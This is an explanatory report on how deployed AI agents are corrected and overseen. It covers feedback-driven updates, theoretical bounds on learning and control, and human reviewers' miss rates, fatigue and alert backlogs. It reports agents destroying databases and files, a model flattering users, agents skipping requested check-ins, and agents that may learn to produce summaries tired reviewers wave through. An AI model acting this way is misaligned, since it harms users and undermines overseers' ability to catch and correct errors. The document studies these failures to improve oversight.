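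OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how plentiful feedback can push a model the wrong way. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This was an error about what helps people more than about a fact, but OpenAI had to correct it in the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

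- Thursday, April 24: the rollout began, and it finished the next day.
- Sunday, April 27: OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night.
- Monday, April 28: it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thus took about three days to detect the problem and about two more to repair it fully, using the system prompt as a stopgap. It had plenty of ratings, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But people can like a flattering answer that does them no good, just as the retailer's customers like refunds they are not owed. The update had caused the problem, so OpenAI could restore a good earlier version. The retailer has no good version to restore because every earlier version of its agent also believes the window is 30 days.

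### The dispute over fast automatic updates

*Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should never stop learning, because their environments keep changing and a model trained once and then frozen will fall behind. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a system for this continual learning, which trains on an agent's live interactions and loads the new weights into the running service. Jackson and colleagues add that real users notice cheating that a simulated test would reward, so each attempt to cheat works as a bug report.

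AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* warns that noisy feedback can make agents worse and that a bad automatic update reaches every running copy. It advises developers to test changes offline before releasing them gradually.

Each day spent testing a fix lets the refund agent approve another 20 wrong refunds. Suppose one untested update in ten introduces an error that affects 100 requests a day for six days. Untested updates would then cause an average of 60 wrong decisions each, so a day of testing prevents more wrong decisions than it allows if it catches more than a third of such errors. A gradual release limits the damage further but slows the repair. If the new version handles only 5% of requests, it will receive one disputed request a day, while the old version wrongly approves the other 19.

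The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Cursor also tested each version before release. The harder problem is choosing the tests. The GPT-4o update did well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model, and no pre-release evaluation measured flattery. If the retailer rewards its agent for satisfied customers and then tests it by customer satisfaction, an agent that refunds everyone will pass. The case for fast updates is therefore strongest where the check is independent of the training signal, as when a program compares each refund with the current policy.

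### Checking that a fix holds

An agent that can state the new window may still apply the old one, so the retailer has to test the agent's decisions. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest a method that works for all three stores. The operator saves the agent's history and the database state just before a mistake, restores both, and runs the agent from there with and without the fix. In their checks, every restored copy of a run ended in the same state as the original, across 200 grid states and 20 AppWorld states.

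The test cases should include requests near the new limit, requests under unchanged rules, and customers who have already received a wrong refund. Each case should start with an empty context, or the agent may repeat a correction from the previous case. The operator should also check the result in the payment database, since an agent's history can include a record of a change that never happened.

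A few correct decisions are weak evidence that the belief has been fixed. Suppose an old copy of the note remains in memory and the agent retrieves it one time in ten. Ten test requests in the disputed range would miss the problem 35% of the time, and it would take 29 to reduce that to 5%. Reviewers who check 20 random decisions a day would need about a month to see 29 such requests, but the retailer can replay that many in an afternoon.

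The retailer should repeat the test whenever the agent rewrites its memory or the developer updates the model, because either change could bring back the old belief. It should also reset its error monitor to zero and use a correct agent's 2% error rate as the baseline. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, systems that did not restart their tests after a change treated 11 memories as reliable because of outdated evidence.

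## Errors that do damage before feedback arrives

A wrong refund is a small loss that the retailer can absorb while it looks for the cause. If the same agent is also allowed to delete customer records and pay suppliers, one mistake could cost more than a year of wrong refunds, and a reviewer who finds it the next morning would be too late to prevent or undo the damage.

### When learning from mistakes is enough

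Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

Let r be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The target is a total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, of order

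r × k × √T

With r = 1 and T = 10,000, the system could lose at most 10,000. The target is 5,000 (50% of that worst case) if k is 50, and 500 (5%) if k is 5. If k exceeds √T, the target is higher than the worst case, so any system would meet it.

Suppose a wrong decision by the refund agent costs at most $40 and the retailer updates the agent once a day, so k is 400. The target then guarantees nothing until the agent has made 160,000 decisions, which takes 400 days. With hourly updates, k is about 17, and the target for the first year is about 4% of the worst case. But r depends on the most expensive decision the agent can make, however rare. If the agent can also make a $400,000 supplier payment, r is 10,000 times as large, and the target rises by the same factor.

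Christiano's argument compares the real agent with an ideal one. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the real agent makes decision y at step t and the ideal agent takes over afterwards. Start with a run in which the ideal agent makes every decision, then hand the decisions over to the real agent one at a time, from the first to the last. Each handover loses the difference between the ideal decision y*ₜ and the real decision yₜ, so the total loss is

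Σ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)], summed over all steps t

Each term is at most r, so training only has to make the losses from single decisions small on average, even if those decisions have lasting effects.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts a model slightly after each example in the direction that reduces its loss. With steps of size η, the total loss relative to the best fixed model is at most of order 1/η + ηT. The first term is large when steps are small, because the model improves slowly, and the second is large when steps are big, because the model changes too much after each example. The sum is smallest when η is 1/√T, which gives a loss of order √T. Christiano works through the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to behave in much the same way. The bounds for delayed feedback grow only with the square root of the delay, so the factor k is larger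 than necessary.

This guarantee requires a convex loss, one whose graph is shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training could settle in a poor one. Christiano still expects a similar bound. He argues that missing the best model hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He says the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and that he would change his mind if new ones were not.

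Some models get stuck in practice, as the refund agent would if GRPO training produced almost no correct refusals to reward. Christiano assumes in his definition that the system sometimes acts at random, which would eventually produce a refusal, but he gives no bound on how long that would take.

The argument also assumes a perfect measure of each decision's value. Christiano sees this assumption as an advantage, because when stakes are low, the main remaining problem is finding a good training objective. Fast retraining does not help a retailer that rewards its agent for customer satisfaction, because satisfaction is an imperfect measure of a decision's value.

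Even an accurate measure may come too late. Christiano raises the objection that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. If an agent makes 400 decisions a day and chooses a supplier whose goods fail after two years, it makes about 292,000 decisions (k) before the failure, and the target guarantees nothing for the first 584,000 years. He therefore lowers the target so that the agent only has to match the ideal agent's expected performance, given what people know at the time. A reviewer could then judge the supplier today by its test reports. That shortens the delay, but an error in the test reports would mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

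A system can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Conditions there could still deteriorate step by step if people did not understand what the AI systems were doing.

### Errors that multiply

The low-stakes target adds up losses of limited size, but some errors grow until somebody corrects them. The data-rate theorem, from control theory, gives the minimum rate of feedback needed to keep these errors bounded. If an uncorrected error multiplies by a factor a at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ a bits per step.

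To see why, suppose a controller knows only that an error lies in an interval of width C. One step later, the interval is a × C wide. A message with M possible values lets the controller divide this wider interval into M parts and learn which one contains the error. At best, each part is a × C / M wide. If M is smaller than a, the remaining uncertainty grows at every step, whatever the controller does.

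The same argument works over many steps. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) explains that a controller with n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states and so can choose among at most 2ⁿ responses. After t steps the original interval has stretched by a factor of aᵗ, so the controller needs at least about aᵗ responses, or t × log₂ a bits, to keep every starting point within a fixed range.

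Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example where one bit per step is enough to keep an error bounded. At each step, the error grows by a factor of 1.5 and is randomly pushed by up to 0.5 in either direction. The controller learns only whether the error is positive, and subtracts 1.5 if it is or adds 1.5 if it isn't. An error between 0 and 2 grows to between 0 and 3, the push widens this to between −0.5 and 3.5, and the correction brings it back to between −2 and 2. Negative errors work the same way, so the error never leaves that range.

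Controlling an error that doubles every step takes more than one bit per step. With exactly one bit, the controller cancels the doubling, but each random push still adds to the uncertainty, which grows without limit. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that three possible messages per step are enough for doubling, and that two are enough for any growth factor below 2. An error that grows 10% per step requires about 0.14 bits per step (log₂ 1.1), or roughly one bit every seven steps. One bit can halve the uncertainty, so it can offset seven steps of growth (a factor of 1.95) but not eight (2.14).

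A controller designed for errors between −2 and 2 will respond far too weakly if a large shock pushes the error to 50. The method of Kostina and colleagues therefore uses an occasional message to check whether the error is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller takes no action while it tests larger and larger ranges until one contains the error.

Lost messages can make even a fast channel inadequate. Suppose an error doubles at each step and half of all reports go missing, while the rest describe the error perfectly. The chance of losing j reports in a row is 1/2ʲ, but the error grows by a factor of 2ʲ over those steps. Long gaps are rare but do so much damage that the average error grows without limit. Shannon capacity, the usual measure of a channel, misses this problem because it places no limit on how long the receiver can wait to decode a message reliably. Sahai and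 Mitter show that control needs "anytime capacity", which also requires messages to become reliable quickly enough to keep up with the growing error.

The theorem is only a rough guide for AI agents. It assumes that the error is a single number, that its growth factor is known and constant, and that corrections take effect immediately. With several variables, the minimum rate is the sum of log₂ a over the variables that grow. Kawan and Yüksel extend the counting argument to some nonlinear systems, where the minimum depends on how fast nearby states move apart. Nobody has measured this for a language-model agent. A fixed delay doesn't change the minimum rate, but the error grows while the controller waits. If the error doubles every hour, a six-hour delay multiplies it by 64.

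The outdated return window causes a steady 20 wrong refunds a day, so a is 1 and the theorem sets no minimum. If customers told their friends that the shop accepts late returns, the number might grow by 10% a day. In the 12 days before right-or-wrong reviews trigger the alarm, the agent would then pay about 430 wrong refunds instead of 240. Faulty notes could multiply similarly if an agent derives new notes from them.

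When errors grow with each action, a slower agent is easier to correct. Suppose a retailer's agent adjusts a price 100 times a day in response to rivals who copy its prices, so that any error grows by 10% per adjustment. Keeping the error under control takes about 14 bits of feedback a day. Ten replies a day of "too high" or "too low" carry at most 10 bits, so the retailer needs either more replies or a limit of about 70 adjustments a day.

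### Errors that nobody can undo

Some errors finish before any feedback can arrive. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a coding agent in Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to how the agent handled junctions, which are links from one folder to another. The reported figures average 466 files a second, so a person who needed ten seconds to notice and stop the agent would have lost more than 4,600 files.

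In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test environment and destroyed a database, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). The agent reported the mistake itself, so it was detected quickly, but backups restored only part of the data.

An agent could avoid such errors by noticing the problem before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair and refuse or ask in the other, which differs only in one respect, such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

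The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back in 63% of tasks that called for a change and 62% of tasks that only called for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared during the task, the agent had already seen it and carried on. These models predate the strongest ones of late 2026. But Liu and colleagues found that skill at completing tasks did not predict skill at holding back, so newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect.

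### Asking before acting

An agent can't learn by trial and error which actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of two unlabelled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so an agent that tries one can't switch to the other's outcome. Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable or that the agent periodically starts over. Other work evaluates the agent only on the situations it reaches, so an agent that has done permanent damage still counts as successful if it acts as well as it can from there.

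*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead gives the agent a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes how risky an action was. Its score is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, calculated as the product of the probabilities for each round. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

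The total risk of catastrophe has to approach zero, because a small average risk per decision can still add up to a likely catastrophe. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should also approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to apply them to similar situations. Let μ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action y in situation x, and π(x) the mentor's choice in that situation. Plaut and colleagues assume that

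|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some constant L. If the mentor approved a refund on day 12, copying that decision on day 13 adds only a little risk.

This assumption alone is too weak. In the worst case, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and in effect tosses a coin to decide which action is safe in each, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 30,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The agent has no answer for at least 29,000 sections and guesses wrong there half the time. Each wrong guess adds a risk of only about 1 in 120,000 on average, but the agent makes so many that its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 2%.

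The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. It must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. Suppose the mentor applies a single return window of between 1 and 100 days. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining windows eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most six. A weaker condition is enough if no opponent can concentrate the inputs on a few situations. The class then needs only a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which it allows every combination of answers. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret and its rate of questions both approach zero under either condition.

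The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weight for each candidate policy and reducing the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. The agent usually follows a policy drawn at random according to these weights, and occasionally asks the mentor a question to update them. To limit the harm from each mistake, the agent also looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor before acting.

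The second check does not depend on how confident the agent is. A refund agent certain of the 30-day window would still ask about a day-20 refund if its mentor had never approved a refund at around 20 days. But it would not ask if the mentor had approved many day-20 refunds before the policy changed. The guarantee assumes that the mentor's policy stays fixed, so the retailer would have to delete the mentor's old answers whenever it changed a rule.

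In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in environments where actions have permanent effects. They separate the reward an agent loses by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation from the reward it loses by ending up in worse situations. An agent that keeps its total risk low in the first model also keeps both losses low.

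### The guarantee in real deployments

The number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of decisions if situations have many features. With n features and T decisions, the 2025 bound on questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows this bound for a million decisions, ignoring constants.

| Features that describe a situation | Questions | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
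| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 50 | 873,000 | 87% |

The bound on lost reward has the same exponent. A refund request easily has ten relevant features, such as the product category, the price and the customer's history, so the agent could ask about half of all requests and still meet the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" and suggest that starting with a set of past decisions could improve them considerably.

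The paper also acknowledges that the agent needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has. The agent that confused a live database with a test copy probably saw two environments that were nearly identical by most measures, even though the right actions in them were opposite. The model also requires a mentor who is always available and answers before the agent acts.

Current agents are poor at knowing when to ask for missing information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get each piece by asking a simulated person the right question. The table shows results for the database tasks, where a pass means at least one success in three attempts.

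| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |

On the programming tasks, no model passed more than 9.4% when it had to ask for missing information. Many gaps became visible only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent with write access may therefore do damage before it discovers what it needs to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions, which improved both its questions and its pass rate, including on the type of task it had not trained on.

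Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. These users often leave out requirements when they request information. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of the information tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of 609 questions from all models, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something already stated.

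The simulated users were imperfect mentors too. About 9% of their answers conflicted with the task, and runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. The theory covers mentors who make mistakes, but it guarantees only that the agent will do almost as well as its mentor.

### Limiting the damage in advance

If an agent cannot reliably tell when to stop, the operator has to decide which actions it may take alone. The most direct method is to have a person approve an action first. If approval costs $5 and prevents a $50,000 mistake, it is worthwhile when the chance of that mistake exceeds 1 in 10,000. For a mistaken $40 refund, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 8.

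It may be that only a few actions need approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents. Cosmic JS, a software company, reports from the study that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible and that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop. If 0.8% of the refund agent's actions needed approval, that would be about three approvals a day. But half of the tool calls in the study were for software engineering, so a retailer's share of irreversible actions could be quite different. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Cursor's *auto review* describes a similar approach, in which an automatic classifier checks only a small share of actions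 because lists of permitted commands and isolated environments already cover many of the others.

The operator should enforce approval in software rather than rely on the agent to ask for it. When users in *PersonaCUABench* asked to review an action first, agents checked with them in only 78% of cases. A payment system, for example, can reject any large transfer that lacks a person's signature, whatever the agent decides.

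Limits on single actions reduce r, the most damage one decision can do. A retailer might let the agent pay refunds of up to $200 and pass larger ones to a person. But an agent can also do great damage through many small actions, as with the 48,000 deleted files, so the operator also needs a limit on the total. If the agent had been required to stop for confirmation after 100 deletions, only 100 files would have been lost.

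An operator can make some actions reversible, for instance by moving deleted files to a recycle bin or holding payments before they go out. The hold has to last about as long as the correction takes. If the retailer holds refunds for one day but needs 12 days to notice the outdated window, it can cancel only the last 20 or so of about 240 wrong payments. If reviewers name the broken rule, so that the retailer notices after one day on average, it can cancel about 13 of 20 wrong payments with the same hold. Backups work only if they are recent, complete and out of the agent's reach, and the operator should test them by restoring data from them.

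Running an agent more slowly reduces k, the number of decisions it makes before it can learn from its mistakes. Suppose a new refund agent starts with 40 requests a day while people handle the other 360. Reviewers still check 20 of its decisions a day, so their right-or-wrong marks still take 12 days to reveal that its refund window is outdated. By then the agent has paid about 24 wrong refunds instead of 240. This approach takes staff time, but the retailer can hand over more requests as the agent's record improves. A slow start does little to prevent a single catastrophic action, which the agent could take on its first day, so the retailer should keep requiring approval for such actions even after the agent handles all 400 requests.

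## Human reviewers as a source of feedback

Human reviewers miss some of the wrong decisions they check, and each can check only a limited number a day. Suppose the retailer's reviewers miss three in five of the wrong refunds they check and never object to a correct one. If they only mark decisions right or wrong, each review then provides 0.015 nats of evidence instead of 0.039, so at 20 checks a day it takes 30 days instead of 12 to detect the outdated window. By then the agent has paid about 600 wrong refunds.

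### Errors that look fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar miss rate when 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Each person worked through six short Python tasks, such as totalling members' bills or ordering a waiting list. The agent wrote the code, which had to pass automatic checks before the person could submit it. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functions.

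The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each participant got two tasks with correct code, two with a silent defect that passed the checks, and two with a defect that made the checks fail. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that the code met every requirement. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

| Silent defect in the code | Fixed | Average confidence |
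|---|---|---|
| Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Keeps a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

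The detection rate varied ninefold between tasks, but confidence hardly changed. Of the 43 human solutions that still contained the defect, 34 had a confidence rating of 4 or 5.

Participants were confident partly because they had checked the code, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required checks. In 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. They recognised it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects in other ways.)

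In the billing task, a test with a cancelled charge passes whether or not the code handles refunds correctly, while a test that a charge and an equal refund add up to zero can reveal an error. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms the customer's name, the product and the amount on a day-20 refund has made three checks, but none of them tests the return window.

People who recognised a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

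A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Reviewers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed check and the defect. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The tasks were short and artificial, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because the stakes felt low.

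### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's accuracy may also depend on how much there is to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard, a program that scores the risk of each action an agent proposes. The guard lets low-risk actions through and escalates the rest to a person. That person catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

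Suppose this reviewer oversees an agent that proposes 100 actions. The 25 actions with the highest risk scores from the guard include 60% of the dangerous ones, and the top 50 include 90%. Actions reach the reviewer as they occur, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous actions escalated | Share of those caught | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
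| 25 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 50 | 90% | 87% | 78% |
| 100 | 100% | 56% | 56% |

Escalating more actions helps at first because the guard lets fewer dangerous ones through. Beyond some point, reviewing extra harmless actions tires the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. In Turan's simulation of 125 actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 did best when the guard escalated 64% of them. At that rate, 42% of dangerous actions still got through, compared with 57% when the guard escalated everything. With a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the guard escalated everything.

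In this model, extra reviews at the end of the day would do no harm if the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first. The reviewer can do this for refunds already paid, but an agent waiting for permission cannot continue until it gets an answer.

The simulation used no data on human fatigue. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and labelled the 125 actions alone. To test whether others would agree with the labels, Turan used three personas played by a language model. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Any sufficiently steep fatigue curve produces a peak below full escalation, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't show where the peak lies for real staff. Turan calls it a modelling result that should motivate a study of people.

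Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence from people. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

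The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the fresh testers did worse than Turan's most exhausted reviewer, who still catches 20%, so Turan's assumption of a perfect fresh reviewer looks far too generous for this kind of prompt. But fatigue may not explain all of the decline, since people who click quickly are likely to reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers were also working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose.

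The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It allowed 116, and the testers rejected only six of those, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a favourable comparison. Willison, a software developer and blogger, agrees that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

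A decline in feedback over months is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

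Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload. However, they had no measure of code quality, and if the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and comment less.

### What approval and interruption rates measure

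Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Some stop seeing prompts altogether. In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

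Anthropic thinks people change how they oversee the agent, and watch for problems instead of approving each step. The rates fit that account, but they don't measure the quality of the oversight. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and someone who never reads them approves 100%. A high approval rate may mean only that most commands are safe. The gap between prompts and plans is also ambiguous, because a user may reject a plan out of preference, not because it contains an error.

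Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help. The data do not show whether the interruptions were justified or how many mistakes users failed to notice.

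Rates of harm would be more informative, but they are harder to compare. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so auto mode's classifier may not explain the whole difference. Both rates also depend on a language model's grading of the harm.

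*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains.

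### When alerts arrive faster than people clear them

Even an accurate reviewer may get to an alert too late. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that AI companies report their time-to-review-and-patch, which is the sum of three delays:

- from the agent's action to the monitor's alert
- from the alert to the start of human review
- from the start of review to mitigation of the problem.

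The sum is close to the correction time defined earlier, although a company may mitigate a problem by stopping the agent before anyone has verified a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Those two and a half hours made up about 90% of the total, and a monitor twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes.

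The middle delay grows when alerts outnumber reviews. Suppose the retailer's monitor raises 30 alerts a day and its reviewers clear 25, oldest first. The backlog grows by five a day and reaches 150 after 30 days, so a new alert then waits six days. If that alert is the first sign of the outdated return window, the agent pays another 120 wrong refunds before a reviewer reads it. After 100 days, a new alert waits 20 days.

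If reviewers take the newest alerts first, most alerts are reviewed quickly, but they never review five a day. They could also clear all 30 by spending a sixth less time on each. That hides the backlog and may cause them to miss more errors, since the people who found silent defects took almost twice as long as those who didn't.

It may be better to look for alerts with a common cause. If 10 of the 30 daily alerts come from the outdated window, correcting it reduces the total to 20 a day. The reviewers can then clear a backlog of 150 in 30 days. The retailer can also slow the agent down until the reviewers catch up.

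A team that can just keep pace on average will still have queues, because alerts come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from an alert to the end of its review is

1 / (c − a) days

where c is the number of reviews the team can complete per day and a is the number of alerts. With a capacity of 25, that is a fifth of a day at 20 alerts and a full day at 24. At 25 alerts or more, the average has no limit.

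Pistillo and colleagues are concerned about much larger surges. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and after automatic filtering people review about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts that needed human review, clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks. Staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents could do more damage and trigger more alerts in the meantime.

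Time-to-review-and-patch leaves out errors that never trigger an alert, so a company could improve its figure by making its monitors less sensitive. Pistillo and colleagues therefore pair it with a test in which the company plants flaws in the agents' work and counts how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

### Whether people can stay in the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An overseer who mostly approves finished work gets less practice doing that work, loses track of what the agent is doing, and is least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation".

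Poor oversight can also distort the feedback that agents learn from. If a developer counts approvals as successes in training, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers approve. More reviews would then reinforce this behaviour.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and requires the person to follow a whole plan as it unfolds. They argue that better tools may not solve the problem either, because explanations still require attention, which tired overseers lack. They also see no evidence yet that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.

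That position paper draws largely on research into other kinds of automation, and some newer evidence is more encouraging. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the next round. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but reviewers may get better if somebody tells them what they missed, information that routine approval prompts never include.

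Reviewers' limited attention is also a reason to ask for fewer reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using automatic monitoring to direct people to the cases that need judgment, and having a named person make the final decision. It cautions that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods. The number of reviews an operator needs also depends on the system. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

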